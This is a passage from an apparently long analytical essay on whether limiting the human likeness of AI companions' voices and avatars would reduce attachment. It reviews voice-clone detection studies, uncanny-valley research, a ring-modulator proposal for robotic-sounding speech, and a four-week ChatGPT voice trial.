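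It would make sense to set *t* from listeners' judgements and use software only for routine checks. The choice of listeners matters too. In 78% of Tang and Groh's trials, the listener did not correctly name the speaker. Someone who has lived with a voice for decades might notice flaws that strangers miss, or recognise the voice through a disguise that fools strangers.

### Likeness to people in general

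A voice that scores only 0.15 for similarity to a celebrity can still be a human voice, so a limit on likeness to people in general needs a different test. Usually, people are given a mix of real and synthetic samples and asked to tell them apart. If they are right half the time, they are doing no better than chance. A rule could require that nine in ten listeners recognise a voice as artificial within a few seconds. Schneier on Security proposed ring modulation for roughly this purpose.

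Commercial voice clones are a long way from meeting such a rule. Barrington and colleagues' listeners identified clones as artificial 61% of the time and real voices as real 67% of the time. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), listeners labelled clones "human" in 58% of trials and real voices in 62%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the synthetic voices did not copy anyone in particular, listeners labelled them "human" in 41% of trials and real voices in 81%. Ivory and colleagues tested 172 adults aged 18 to 30, who judged 54% of voices and 65% of faces correctly. Skill at one task hardly predicted skill at the other. Participants' confidence somewhat predicted their accuracy with faces, but not with voices.

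People can even do worse than chance at spotting AI-generated material. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), which used 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, people relied on hesitations, pauses and emotional tone, which speech generators increasingly reproduce. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports that people recognised faces made with ChatGPT as synthetic only 20% of the time. Results for images vary widely. *What you see is not what you get anymore* cites a study in which more than 50,000 people correctly identified 76% of synthetic photographs. The images in that study included full-length figures and group scenes as well as portraits.

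These tests have two weaknesses as a basis for a cap. First, the result depends on what else is in the test. Lavan and colleagues used the same 40 human recordings in two experiments, and listeners called them human 81% of the time alongside the generic synthetic voices but only 62% of the time alongside clones. A regulator would have to fix the comparison set, or companies could choose one that made their voices seem artificial enough to meet the cap. Second, the tests warn people that some samples are fake. Ivory and colleagues suspect that people are worse at spotting fakes in everyday life, without that warning.

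Teaching people to detect synthetic voices may not help much. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to these voices but did not make listeners better at identifying them.

There is no equivalent of a voice embedding for measuring how human a chatbot's manner is in text. One approach is to count human-like features. Karami and colleagues identified their 17 behaviours by having two people code ChatGPT's replies by hand, and they describe their reading as generous. For example, they counted openings such as "I see" as a sign of embodiment. A rule that limited the number of such features would penalise ordinary English. It would also treat a polite apology and a declaration of love as equally serious unless it weighted the features.

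The other approach is to ask readers how human a chatbot seems. *COMPANIONSIM* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) combined the two approaches, and its results cast doubt on using either measure alone.

### When human-like claims make a chatbot seem less human

Anthis and colleagues used a language model to write both sides of 2,240 short conversations between a user and a chatbot. In most of them, the chatbot was instructed to show one behaviour, such as claiming to have a sister, describing its own emotions or calling the user "my darling". In others, it was instructed to state that it was an AI, and in a control group it had no special instructions. The researchers asked 628 Americans, and later 3,646 people in the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria, to read the conversations. Participants rated the chatbot on scales such as "machinelike" to "humanlike" and "artificial" to "lifelike",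 and rated how likable and trustworthy it was.

In the larger study, the companion-like behaviours slightly lowered all of these ratings, including human-likeness. Human-likeness also fell in the first study, but the overall effect was not statistically significant. Claiming to be in a relationship with the user reduced human-likeness more than any other human-like claim. Claims to have relationships with other people, to have a body or to be thinking also reduced it in the larger study. Readers may have found such claims insincere, or noticed that they didn't match what they knew about chatbots.

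In the same study, the chatbot's rated human-likeness fell about as much when it claimed a relationship as when it said it was an AI. A developer could therefore meet a cap on rated human-likeness either by adding a disclaimer or by having the chatbot claim a relationship with its users, for example by calling them "darling". Few advocates of caps would accept the second as a safeguard. A count of human-like claims would distinguish between the two, but a claimed relationship would raise the count even though it made the chatbot seem less human-like to readers.

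The participants read other people's conversations, which limits what the result shows about users. Someone who has talked with a chatbot for weeks may find it comforting to be called "my darling", even if a stranger reading the transcript finds it ridiculous. The Replika users in Laestadius and colleagues' study felt responsible for a chatbot that claimed to have needs, and it hardly matters to them whether an onlooker would find it lifelike. The conversations were also only four to eight messages long, too short for a relationship to develop.

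Voices can also seem less human without being trusted less. Lavan and colleagues' listeners rated the generic synthetic voices as much less real than human ones (45 against 64 on a 100-point scale) but slightly more trustworthy (58 against 54). This suggests that a more realistic voice doesn't always earn more trust, although a first impression from a single sentence is very different from attachment.

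Machine similarity, perceived human-likeness and attachment do not always increase together because they depend on different things. A network compares acoustic patterns. A listener also draws on expectations, context and familiarity with the speaker. Attachment depends on what happens between the user and the AI over time. A developer could meet a strict limit on similarity to a celebrity by using a warm, anonymous human voice, and users might become just as attached to it.

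A cap meant to protect someone's likeness should be based on similarity, and a threshold based on listeners' judgements would be workable now. To prevent an AI from replacing people, a developer would have to choose the limit by its effect on users. That would mean tracking users' attachment to the AI and their other relationships for months, whereas most of the tests described here take less than an hour.

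## Faces and bodies: the uncanny valley and stylised avatars

A developer can keep an avatar from passing for a person by drawing it as a cartoon. Many designers already do this, mainly to avoid unsettling users rather than to prevent substitution. Roboticists have suspected since 1970 that people recoil from figures that look almost human. If they do, people may avoid very lifelike machines without any rule to protect them. But under this theory, the reason to use simpler figures is that people like them more, which makes it an awkward argument for anyone who wants to prevent attachment.

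### Mori's curve

The theory comes from a short essay that Masahiro Mori, then a robotics professor in Tokyo, published in an obscure Japanese journal in 1970. The authorised translation, *The Uncanny Valley* (2012), includes a graph that plots people's affinity for a figure against how human it looks.

Mori placed an industrial robot arm near the origin of his graph, because it has no face or legs and people feel almost nothing for it. A toy robot with a face, arms and legs is halfway up the first slope, and he observed that children seem deeply attached to such toys. Affinity reaches a first peak at a moderate likeness and then drops below zero. Mori placed a realistic prosthetic hand near the bottom of this valley. The hand becomes eerie when someone mistakes it for a real one, shakes it and finds it cold and limp. Beyond the valley, affinity rises to a second, higher peak, where he placed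 healthy people.

A figure's place on the curve also depends on how people encounter it. The puppets of Japan's bunraku theatre do not look very human up close, but Mori put them on the far side of the valley because audiences see them from a distance, in motion and in the middle of a story. He thought movement made the peaks higher and the valley deeper. A robot at the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka smiled using 29 pairs of artificial facial muscles. Its designer said the smile turned creepy when slowed to half speed.

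Mori advised designers to aim for the first peak, which offers "a moderate degree of human likeness and a considerable sense of affinity", because trying for the second risked a fall into the valley. He suggested eyeglasses as a model, since they look nothing like eyes but can still improve a face. He also suggested a wooden hand, made by a carver of Buddhist statues, that had jointed fingers and graceful curves but no fingerprints. In 2012 he still saw no reason to build a robot that looks exactly like a person.

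Mori drew the uncanny valley curve without measurements, relying on personal experience and conjecture, as Mara, Appel and Gnambs (2022) note in *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*. The essay *No Place for Robots* counts more than ten thousand English-language articles and chapters that mention the valley, and criticises the treatment of the idea as almost a law of nature.

### Why an almost-human face might disturb people

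Researchers still disagree about what causes the uncanny valley. *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2022) describes several competing explanations and related experiments.

One explanation is category confusion. A figure halfway between a doll and a person is hard to classify, and that difficulty may be unpleasant. Experimenters test this by blending one image into another in small steps, such as a computer-generated face into a photograph of a person. If the explanation is right, people should feel most uneasy around the point where they take longest to classify the image.

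A figure may also seem uncanny because its parts do not match. Human skin leads people to expect human eyes, so glassy or oversized eyes look wrong. Experimenters test this by swapping or distorting single features. Mori's prosthetic hand fits this explanation well, because it looks warm and feels cold.

The psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner proposed in 2012 that people feel this unease when a machine seems to have experiences, or when a human being seems to lack them. Their study materials included a written description of a supercomputer, so the effect may not require a face. A chatbot that uses very warm language may cause similar unease.

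These explanations lead to different predictions about perfect imitation. If confusion or mismatch causes the unease, better graphics will end it, because a face that everyone takes for human is neither ambiguous nor inconsistent. If perceived mind is the cause, people could remain uneasy about a flawless face as long as they know a machine is behind it. That unease would then still discourage people from growing close to an AI companion that says it is an AI.

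### What the meta-analyses found

Diel and colleagues combined 247 results from 72 studies and found a large effect. On average, uncanny figures were rated 1.01 standard deviations below better-liked ones (a Hedges' g of 1.01). If ratings follow a bell curve, about 84% of the ratings of the better-liked figures are above the average for the uncanny ones. People also tended to avoid uncanny figures and to look at them for less time.

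The effect was largest (1.46) when experimenters distorted faces. It was 0.94 when they blended two images and 0.99 when they varied how realistically a computer drew the same character. The ranges of uncertainty overlap too much to show which explanation is right. The result for distorted faces also provides little evidence about commercial avatars, because people can be expected to dislike a deliberately distorted face, and a skilled artist may be able to draw a half-realistic face that nobody minds.

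Some experiments found no valley. Diel and colleagues cite one in which affinity rose steadily with human likeness, a pattern described as an "uncanny slope". Differences in measurement may explain part of the disagreement, since the 72 studies used 39 different measures of people's feelings. Some studies measured how eerie a figure seemed, while others measured only how pleasant it was, and a dull figure can score low on pleasantness without disturbing anyone.

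Mara and colleagues avoided this problem by including only studies that assessed real robots with the same questionnaire. They analysed 131 ratings from 49 studies with 3,556 participants. People liked robots more as their human likeness rose from low to medium. The researchers could not test whether people like highly human-like robots less, because very few of the studies used them.

For robots, the first slope is therefore the best-supported part of Mori's curve. On that slope, people like a robot less when it looks less human, so a strict enough cap on human-like appearance would probably make them less fond of it. The valley is real for some figures, but it is much less certain that every designer who pursues realism has to pass through it.

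### Whether realistic avatars still put people off

The uncanny valley could limit the replacement of people only if commercial products stayed in it. Many AI-generated still images are already past it, since people often take them for photographs. A talking avatar is harder to get right because its lips, eyes and expressions all have to move convincingly.

Baake, Schmitt and Metag (2025), in *Balancing realism and trustworthiness*, tested talking avatars on 491 adults in Germany. Each participant watched a one-minute video in which an AI-generated presenter explained research on gene therapy for colour blindness. The presenter was male or female, and realistic or cartoon-like, but the script was the same. Participants then rated the presenter's expertise, integrity and benevolence on five-point scales. The researchers had expected viewers to trust the cartoon-like presenters more.

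The realistic avatars scored higher on all three. The difference was clearest for benevolence, where the realistic woman averaged 3.78 and the cartoon woman 3.41, while the realistic man averaged 3.81 and the cartoon man 3.57. These effects were small. Realism accounted for about 4% of the variation in benevolence ratings and 1% in expertise ratings, after allowing for other factors. The cartoon man received the highest expertise score of the four avatars.

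The experiment used only one video for each type of avatar, so an odd expression in a single clip could have influenced the result. The "highly realistic" avatars averaged 2.90 out of 5 for realism, slightly below the middle of the scale, and Baake and colleagues acknowledge that this may not have been realistic enough to cause unease. They discuss the idea that the uncanny valley protects people by prompting them to examine a lifelike machine more carefully, but they saw no sign of this effect. They did not tell participants beforehand that the presenters were artificial, so the experiment did not test how people respond to a realistic avatar that is clearly labelled.

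In a field study for *Have We Crossed the Uncanny Valley?* (2021), Seymour, Yuan and colleagues staged 18 live conversations between two avatars at SIGGRAPH, a computer-graphics conference. One avatar was nearly photorealistic and the other was a cartoon caricature, and a person controlled each one. Observers trusted the realistic avatar more, felt more affinity for it and preferred it as a virtual agent. The differences were medium to large, and affinity and preference were stronger among observers using virtual-reality headsets than among those watching a flat screen. Seymour and colleagues concluded that avatars can now cross the valley in real time.

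But the same person animated the realistic avatar every time, while a series of guests animated the caricatures, so observers may have liked the practised host more. People who attend a graphics conference are also likely to admire good graphics more than most users would.

Canales, Roble and Neff separated style from identity more carefully in *The Impact of Avatar Stylization on Trust*. They asked 66 people to imagine that a doctor had found a possibly cancerous lump in their kidney, and then to interview three doctors in virtual reality about a second opinion. One doctor looked realistic, one was a caricature and one was in between, and the researchers varied which doctor appeared in which style. Style hardly affected trust ratings, but when participants had to choose a doctor, they chose the in-between style more often than chance would predict, roughly as Mori would have expected.

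Few participants seemed aware of this preference. Forty-four said they chose the doctor for qualifications or competence, and only three mentioned the avatar's features. Seven thought all three doctors had the same or a similar style. One of the doctors did badly in every style, so the particular doctor mattered more than how realistically the artists had drawn him.

Tao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of virtual avatar appearance realism on perceptual interaction experience*, pooled 13 studies with 2,343 participants in a network meta-analysis. This method can compare two kinds of avatar that no study has compared directly, as long as other studies have compared each with a third kind. The researchers sorted avatars into high, medium and low realism, with cartoons in the lowest group.

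People found highly realistic avatars more attractive than the other two kinds and trusted them more than cartoons. The difference in trust was 0.55 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 1.09, so the true advantage could be negligible or large. Medium-realism avatars ranked as the eeriest, as Mori's curve predicts, but only five studies had measured eeriness, and the differences were at most 0.16 standard deviations and not statistically significant. The pooled results are not independent support for the earlier ones, because the pool included the experiment by Canales and colleagues and an earlier paper from Seymour's team with a nearly identical title.

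In virtual reality, cartoon avatars ranked last for attractiveness and trust, but on ordinary screens they ranked second, below highly realistic avatars and above medium-realism ones. Tao and colleagues suggest this is because people are used to seeing cartoons on televisions and phones. The result for ordinary screens is probably more relevant to companion chatbots, since most people talk to them on a phone.

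### Copies of familiar people

Most of these avatars showed strangers. People may be harder to satisfy when they know the face, which would matter for replicas of relatives or celebrities. Liu, Haque and Yumak (2025), in *I don't like my avatar*, recruited 11 pairs of classmates or co-workers and made a realistic and a cartoon double of each person. They recorded each person's facial movements and voice during a conversation and used the recordings for both versions. Each participant then watched doubles of themselves, their partner and a stranger.

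Participants found the realistic doubles easier to identify as the real person than the cartoons, and felt more like they were with someone when watching them. They also found the realistic doubles eerier and less appealing. They found their own doubles significantly eerier than those of strangers, with their partners' doubles in between.

This may be a natural obstacle to replicas, but the evidence is thin. The experiment had only 22 participants, and the dislike of realism was not significantly stronger for familiar faces than for unfamiliar ones. Poor lighting and quick head movements during recording made some of the realistic faces jitter, which the researchers had to correct by hand. They also lacked exact matches for some hairstyles and skin details. A company with better equipment could fix these faults. A widow might also react differently to her husband's face than a student would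 to a classmate's.

de Souza Cardoso, Schleising and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral and Perceptual Responses to 3D Character and Volumetric Avatars*, compared two kinds of realism. A volumetric avatar reproduces a real person's appearance and movement from depth-camera footage, whereas a character avatar is a digital model that software animates. Twenty-one people had three minutes to disable a flashing, beeping device while two avatars of the same actor, one of each kind, gave them conflicting instructions.

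Participants did not rate either kind of avatar as detectably more trustworthy or more present. When the instructions conflicted, they followed whichever they heard first 65% of the time. The experiment had so few participants that it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.64 standard deviations or more, and it could easily have missed a modest advantage for one kind. Both avatars were also fairly realistic, so the result is not evidence about cartoons.

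The volumetric avatar did score higher on one part of a scale for how much two parties' feelings affect each other, which is closer to attachment than a rating of competence is. But this result came from one of fifteen comparisons, and the researchers had left the scale out of their main analysis because the encounter was so brief and practical.

None of these studies measured substitution. Baake and colleagues measured only trustworthiness, while Seymour and colleagues also measured affinity and preference. Tao and colleagues pooled results on trust, attractiveness and eeriness. Liu and colleagues asked about appeal, eeriness and the sense of another person's presence, and de Souza Cardoso and colleagues recorded trust, presence and obedience to instructions. Canales and colleagues had people choose between avatars, but participants could not choose to see a human doctor in person. Nobody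 tracked whether participants grew attached to an avatar or spent less time with friends. Tao and colleagues note that there is still little research on the avatars of AI companions.

### What each kind of stylisation does

Making a face cartoonish can involve several separate design decisions. For a 2023 experiment reported in *Consistency of Virtual Human Faces*, Dubosc, Gorisse and colleagues turned realistic characters into cartoons by enlarging the eyes, caricaturing the shape of the face and reducing the detail of the skin. Each of these changes makes a face less realistic, but they affect its appeal differently.

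In a 2015 experiment described by Dubosc and colleagues, Zell and colleagues varied the shape of characters' faces separately from their material, meaning the texture and shading of the skin. Shape mostly determined how realistic a character looked, and material mostly determined how appealing it was. Smooth, even skin made characters more attractive, perhaps because people associate it with youth and health. Characters with a cartoon shape and realistic skin looked eerie.

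A developer could therefore meet a cap on realism and still have an attractive avatar by exaggerating the shape of its face and giving it smooth skin.

**Proportions.** Large eyes are eerie on an otherwise realistic face, but artists often use them on smooth, stylised faces to make characters more attractive. Dubosc and colleagues give the example of Gollum in the *Lord of the Rings* films, whose large eyes and highly detailed skin are meant to unsettle. They also cite research in which people judged large-eyed human faces to be more honest and less dominant. Canales and colleagues cite another experiment, in which people found cartoon proportions friendlier and realistic proportions more suitable for medical uses. Friendliness and apparent honesty are useful in a companion, so making an avatar look less human in these ways could make it easier to confide in.

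**Motion.** People forgive clumsy animation more readily in a cartoon than in a realistic figure. A stylised face needs exaggerated expressions to convey as much emotion as a real one. Dubosc and colleagues showed 135 people thirty-second clips of a man and a woman, each in three styles and at four levels of expressiveness. Stronger expressions generally made the characters eerier and less attractive. At the strongest level, participants found the semi-realistic woman the most attractive of her three versions but preferred the realistic man to the semi-realistic one, so no single level of realism was best for both characters.

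Human movement can also make up for an inhuman appearance. Canales and colleagues describe an experiment in which the most likeable character had a robot's body but a real human voice and movements motion-captured from a person. It was more likeable than a character with a realistic human body. A rule that limited only an avatar's appearance would allow such a character.

Researchers also don't know exactly where Mori's first peak lies. In one study that Canales and colleagues review, people rated the most abstract and the most realistic of ten styles highest for appeal and trustworthiness. In another, people preferred blends from the middle of the range. The artists' skill and style may matter as much as the amount of realism.

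### The trouble with a likeable cartoon

Mori wanted people to feel comfortable with machines, whereas advocates of caps on imitation want to stop machines from taking the place of people. Both may recommend a cartoon, but Mori recommended it because it is the most likeable figure that designers can safely produce. Turning a half-realistic avatar in the valley into a cartoon makes it more likeable and removes any discomfort that was keeping users away.

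For an avatar that has already crossed the valley, moving back to the first peak should reduce affinity by the difference in height between the two peaks. The nearest thing to an estimate of that difference is Tao and colleagues' result for trust, which ranges from almost nothing to a full standard deviation. So making today's best avatars cartoonish may well weaken people's response to them a little. In 1970, when no robot could reach the second peak, aiming for the first peak would only have made robots more likeable.

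Even a real drop in trust or attractiveness might not reduce attachment. People form lasting bonds with drawn characters, and Replika's users became dependent on a companion whose avatar looked plainly artificial. Those users had months of conversation to become attached, whereas the experiments on realism mostly recorded first impressions. A face probably matters most when people are deciding whether to talk to a figure, and less once they have a history with it.

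There are better reasons to prefer a cartoon avatar, and they apply whether or not the user is neglecting friends. A cartoon lets people see at a glance that they are dealing with something artificial, which matters in a video call from a supposed relative or when a child talks to an AI tutor. It may also prevent some unearned trust. Baake and colleagues gave all their avatars the same script, yet the realistic ones were rated higher for honesty and goodwill. That extra trust could be dangerous when an avatar is selling something, though it might help a patient accept sound medical advice.

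A developer could in theory weaken attachment by making an avatar eerie. This would be unpleasant for everyone, including people with no other company, and users might get used to it. A gentler alternative is to make the avatar less humanlike, moving back down the first slope of Mori's curve, past the toy robot and towards the industrial arm. In a companion app this would mean an avatar with no face, or no avatar at all. Users would still have the app's voice and conversation.

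## Voices: making synthetic speech sound synthetic

A companion app without a face can still sound human, because modern synthetic speech reproduces a human speaker's breaths, hesitations and changes of tone. In January 2025 the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan proposed undoing this resemblance by having all talking AIs and robots use ring modulators, which give speech a metallic buzz (Berkman Klein Center, *AI Voices Should Sound Robotic Again*, 2025).

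### How the ring modulator works

A ring modulator multiplies one signal by another, in this case the voice by a steady, low-frequency wave. The full essay on Schneier on Security suggests a wave of 30 to 80 Hz (cycles per second) and a strength of at least 20%. Schneier and Raghavan made samples at 25% and 40% with a 50-line script written by an AI model.

Multiplying two pure tones produces one new tone at the difference between their frequencies and another at the sum, each with half the amplitude:

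cos(*a*) × cos(*b*) = ½ cos(*a* − *b*) + ½ cos(*a* + *b*)

Cycling '74's *Synthesis Tutorial 2*, a guide for people who program sound, describes the same equal division of energy. If one component of a voice is a 200 Hz tone with an amplitude of 1, multiplying it by a 30 Hz wave produces tones at 170 and 230 Hz, each with an amplitude of 0.5. If a strength of 25% means mixing three parts of the original with one part of the modulated copy, the result has the 200 Hz tone at an amplitude of 0.75 and the two new tones at 0.125 each.

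A vowel sung or spoken at 200 Hz also contains tones at 400 Hz, 600 Hz and so on, and listeners hear them all as a single note because they are multiples of 200. The modulator adds tones 30 Hz above and below each one. These added tones are not multiples of 200, so the voice sounds rough. The words should still be intelligible, since the resonances that distinguish one vowel from another are typically hundreds of hertz apart.

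The effect is also a fast tremor in loudness. At 25%, the amplitude swings between its full value and half of it thirty times a second. Language Log's *Your tension has been exterminated* (2015) notes that 30 Hz is near the point where people stop hearing separate pulses and start hearing a continuous sound. The BBC used about this frequency in the 1960s for the Daleks, the villains of *Doctor Who*. Schneier and Raghavan are relying on that history, because audiences have already learned from it what the sound means. They think people would recognise it in any language and within a second, which is too short for a spoken label.

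### Objections to the buzz

One reader of Schneier on Security called the samples grating, another felt a painful rumble through headphones, and a third, whose hearing is poor, could barely follow the stronger version. Several readers thought the voices sounded like a bad phone connection. If so, listeners might blame the line and never suspect a machine. These are only a few comments on homemade samples, but Schneier and Raghavan report no listening test to support their statement that the modulator leaves speech intelligible. They expect companies to try different settings and converge on a good balance.

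Better settings might satisfy people who only find the synthetic sound unpleasant. People with hearing loss would probably need to be able to turn the effect off, and patients who speak through a synthetic version of their own lost voice would need an exemption. But if an app lets users turn the effect off, any of them can choose the human voice.

The effect is also easy to remove. At 25% strength, the modulator multiplies the voice by a factor that varies between 0.5 and 1. Software can work out the timing of the wave, divide by the same factor, and recover something close to the clean voice. At 50% strength or more, the factor reaches zero and some of the signal is lost, but the speech would sound much harsher.

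Scammers would never add the modulator. One reader compared the proposal to the "evil bit", a joke internet standard that required senders to label malicious data as malicious. Schneier and Raghavan accept that criminals will ignore the rule, but they argue that most synthetic speech will come from large companies' popular services and that people deserve to know when they are hearing it.

Another reader argued that the rule would make fraud easier, and this objection is harder to answer. As more companies add a buzz to their synthetic voices, people will be more likely to assume that a caller without one is human, and a scammer can exploit this by leaving the buzz out. People would have to learn that a buzz indicates a machine, but that a voice without one may still be synthetic.

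Even a perfect modulator would only help people recognise a machine, and users of a companion app already know they are talking to one. A buzzing voice might still weaken attachment by making the illusion harder to enjoy or long conversations tiresome. Schneier and Raghavan offer no evidence that it would, and users might get used to the sound. Lavan and colleagues' listeners also trusted the less human voices slightly more.

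### Gentler ways to sound artificial

Some of the same readers suggested less abrasive cues. One proposed making AI voices less expressive than the average person's, so that they sounded like "very dull humans". Another suggested a monotone with a clumsy rhythm, and noted that tonal languages, in which pitch changes the meaning of a word, would need an equivalent. A third heard fillers such as "um" and "like" as an attempt to manipulate him, and asked for a neutral, soft-spoken android.

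Developers could also leave out audible breaths, since machines don't breathe, and have the AI pause before it answers. Users would lose almost nothing without breaths and fillers, and the speech would be no harder to understand. But a short clip of such a voice could still pass for a person, so these changes would not give listeners the instant recognition that Schneier and Raghavan want.

Some indirect evidence about slower turn-taking comes from ChatGPT's two voice modes. The older Standard Voice Mode transcribed what the user said, generated a written reply and then converted it to speech. The faster Advanced Voice Mode uses a single model that takes in and produces audio in real time. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to look for emotional cues, such as requests for support or expressions of affection,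 in conversations from late 2024. The cues were slightly more common in the older mode. This is weak evidence about the effect of speed, because users had chosen which mode to use and many were new to the advanced one. Still, the slower mode evidently did not prevent users from engaging emotionally.

### A voice that fits the machine

The speech researcher Roger Moore wants robots to sound like robots for a different reason. In *Is Spoken Language All-or-Nothing?* (2016), he argued that a human voice misleads people about what a machine can do. He cited a survey in which only 13% of respondents used an assistant such as Siri every day, while 46% had tried one once and given up. A speech system becomes more usable as it becomes more flexible, until people no longer know what they can say to it. Usability then collapses, which Moore calls the "habitability gap".

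He traced it to conflicting cues, which also produce the uncanny valley in his mathematical model. Designers can avoid the conflict by matching the other parts of a system to its weakest part, so a machine with a poor understanding of language should have a robotic voice.

*A ‘Canny’ Approach to Spoken Language Interfaces* (Moore, 2019) proposes design rules for matching a device's speech to the device. Its size should determine the length of the simulated vocal tract, its material should determine the timbre, and its cognitive abilities should determine how complex its sentences are. *Giving Robots a Voice* (2024) describes a way to find suitable voices by experiment. People adjusted synthetic voices to suit 175 robots, and the researchers used ratings of the robots to predict voices for new ones.

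A voice can suit a robot without discouraging attachment. *A Biomimetic Vocalisation System for MiRo* (2017) describes an animal-like robot whose sounds come from a synthesiser modelled on mammals and tuned to the robot's body. Nobody would mistake MiRo for a person, but its designers credit the voice with making it more attractive, just as a good cartoonist can make an avatar more likeable by making it less realistic. *Sound design for HRI* deals more directly with the purpose of limiting imitation. Its researchers asked 99 people about three voices for an animal-shaped robot, looking for a mix of human and robotic qualities that might reduce users' tendency to anthropomorphise. But according to *The right kind of unnatural*, a voice personifies any system that uses it, so a robotic timbre may only change the character that people imagine.

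Moore anticipated the objection that people will get used to a mismatched voice. He replied that this takes long exposure, but first encounters determine whether people come back. That is a good answer for a tool that people abandon after one try, but someone who talks to an AI companion every night has time to get used to its voice, whether it sounds human or robotic.

Moore's premise is also out of date. Assistants in 2016 often failed to understand simple requests, but current systems can converse at length on almost any subject, so his rule would now allow them a much more human voice. It would remain strict only if "what the machine can do" included the things a friend does, such as visiting someone in hospital. Whether those things should count is a question about friendship that can't be answered with a model of perception. In *Whither the Priors for (Vocal) Interactivity?* (2022),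 Moore acknowledged a more basic gap, which is that the theory could not yet supply the criteria designers need.

### A four-week trial of three chatbots

Advocates of plainer voices generally assume that people will become less attached to them. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this assumption. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI paid participants $100 to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 US adults who enrolled, 981 completed the study. Participants were about 40 years old on average, and 52% were women. About 70% had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, and 72% had never used a companion chatbot.

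The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Both voice groups heard one of the same two voices, which resembled a man and a woman, so nobody heard a voice that sounded like a machine. The two groups differed only in the hidden instructions to the model. In the engaging version, the model was to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and to reflect the user's emotions. In the neutral version, it was to be "formal, composed, and efficient", whatever the user was feeling.

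Participants answered four questionnaires:

- **Loneliness**, from 1 to 4, with statements such as "I feel left out." The average at the start was 2.22.
- **Socialising**, from 0 to 5, with questions such as how many friends the person had seen or heard from in the past week. The average at the start was 3.23.
- **Emotional dependence**, from 1 to 5, with statements such as "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot." The average after the first week was 1.45.
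- **Problematic use**, from 1 to 5, covering lost sleep, neglected tasks and failed attempts to cut down. The average after the first week was 1.20.

Fang and colleagues then used regression to predict each person's final scores, controlling for earlier scores, age, gender, assigned topic and average daily use. The coefficients below are differences in points on each scale.

| Outcome | Neutral voice compared with text | Engaging voice compared with text | Each extra standard deviation of daily use |
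|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Loneliness | −0.040 | −0.034 | +0.034 |
| Socialising | +0.012 (not significant) | +0.030 (not significant) | −0.054 |
| Emotional dependence | −0.074 | −0.114 | +0.106 |
| Problematic use | −0.029 | −0.041 | +0.040 |

Among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, those who used either voice ended up less dependent than those who typed. The differences were small, and the largest, 0.114 points, was less than a sixth of the standard deviation in people's earlier dependence scores.

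A second regression allowed the effect of daily use to differ between the three versions. For each extra standard deviation of daily use, socialising was 0.035 points lower with text, 0.049 lower with the engaging voice and 0.090 lower with the neutral voice. The neutral voice differed significantly from text, but the engaging voice did not. Problematic use also rose faster with daily use among people who had the neutral voice. At about one standard deviation above average daily use, the neutral voice no longer had an advantage over text on that measure. Its advantage on emotional dependence did not shrink significantly.

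### Why a plainer voice may not be safer

The estimates suggest that the neutral voice produced more dependence than the engaging one, and that its heaviest users kept up fewer of their social contacts. Both results are evidence against the idea that removing warmth from a voice protects people.

One possible reason is that the formal manner made the chatbot less helpful without making people less inclined to confide in it. Fang and colleagues used a language model to classify the chatbots' replies, and it labeled 28.5% of the neutral voice's messages as empathetic, compared with 42.7% of the engaging voice's. The neutral voice also missed more opportunities to offer support (12.6% of messages against 8.3%). Yet people shared problems and sought support about as often with either voice.

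The results for text also fit poorly with a ranking of designs by how human they are. The text chatbot had no voice, but 47.4% of its messages were empathetic, and its users revealed more about themselves than the voice users did. Fang and colleagues suggest that typing is more private, and that people who read a reply can imagine whatever voice they find most comfortable. The second idea resembles Walther's explanation of why people who know each other only through text can feel so close.

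Whether a voice matches the user's gender may matter more than how expressive it is. In an exploratory analysis, people assigned a voice of the opposite gender finished the study 0.17 points lonelier and 0.16 points more dependent. Both differences are larger than any between the three versions, but the analysis tested dozens of predictors, so some could look important by chance.

### What the trial cannot settle

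The voice results are probably weaker than they appear. The main regression table lists 981 observations but 4,896 residual degrees of freedom, the number that five rows per participant would produce (981 × 5 − 9). If the analysis counted each person's final score five times, the correct standard errors would be about 2.2 times the published ones. The link between the engaging voice and lower dependence would remain significant, but the neutral voice's links to lower dependence and, among heavy users, to less socialising would not.

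Fang and colleagues also fitted a model to the weekly scores that accounted for repeated measurements of the same person, and found no significant effect of either voice on any of the four outcomes. The trial therefore does not support the idea that a plainer voice is safer, but it is not good evidence that an expressive voice protects people.

Controlling for time spent also hides one way a voice could do harm. If an engaging voice makes people more dependent by keeping them talking, a comparison between people who talked for equally long will miss it. People used the text version for an average of 4.35 minutes a day, the neutral voice for 5.56 and the engaging voice for 6.16. Phang and colleagues, who analysed the same trial in a companion paper, found that the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with a free choice of topic. The heaviest users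 also socialised less and became more dependent over the four weeks. Companies have a commercial reason to look for such voices, and the forum post *What should the norms around AI voices be?* warns that they could test slight variations of a voice to find the one that best holds users' attention.

The researchers did not assign anyone to long use, so the neutral voice may not be the reason that people who used it at length socialised less. People with fewer social contacts at the start tended to use the chatbot slightly more. Those who talked at length to a deliberately formal voice may also have had fewer other people to talk to than those who talked at length to a charming one.

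Other features of the study make small effects hard to detect. The study first measured dependence and problematic use after participants had spent a week with their assigned chatbot, so the adjusted results exclude any attachment that formed in that week. People in the voice groups could also type. More than 60% of those enrolled dropped out or failed to meet the requirements, and the study had no comparison group without a chatbot. Most of those who stayed used the chatbot for little more than the required five minutes a day.

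Phang and colleagues analysed 398,707 ChatGPT conversations from ordinary use, outside the trial, and found most kinds of emotional cue three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. The trial's randomised participants showed no such clear difference, which suggests that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. Some of them might type instead if there were no voice mode.

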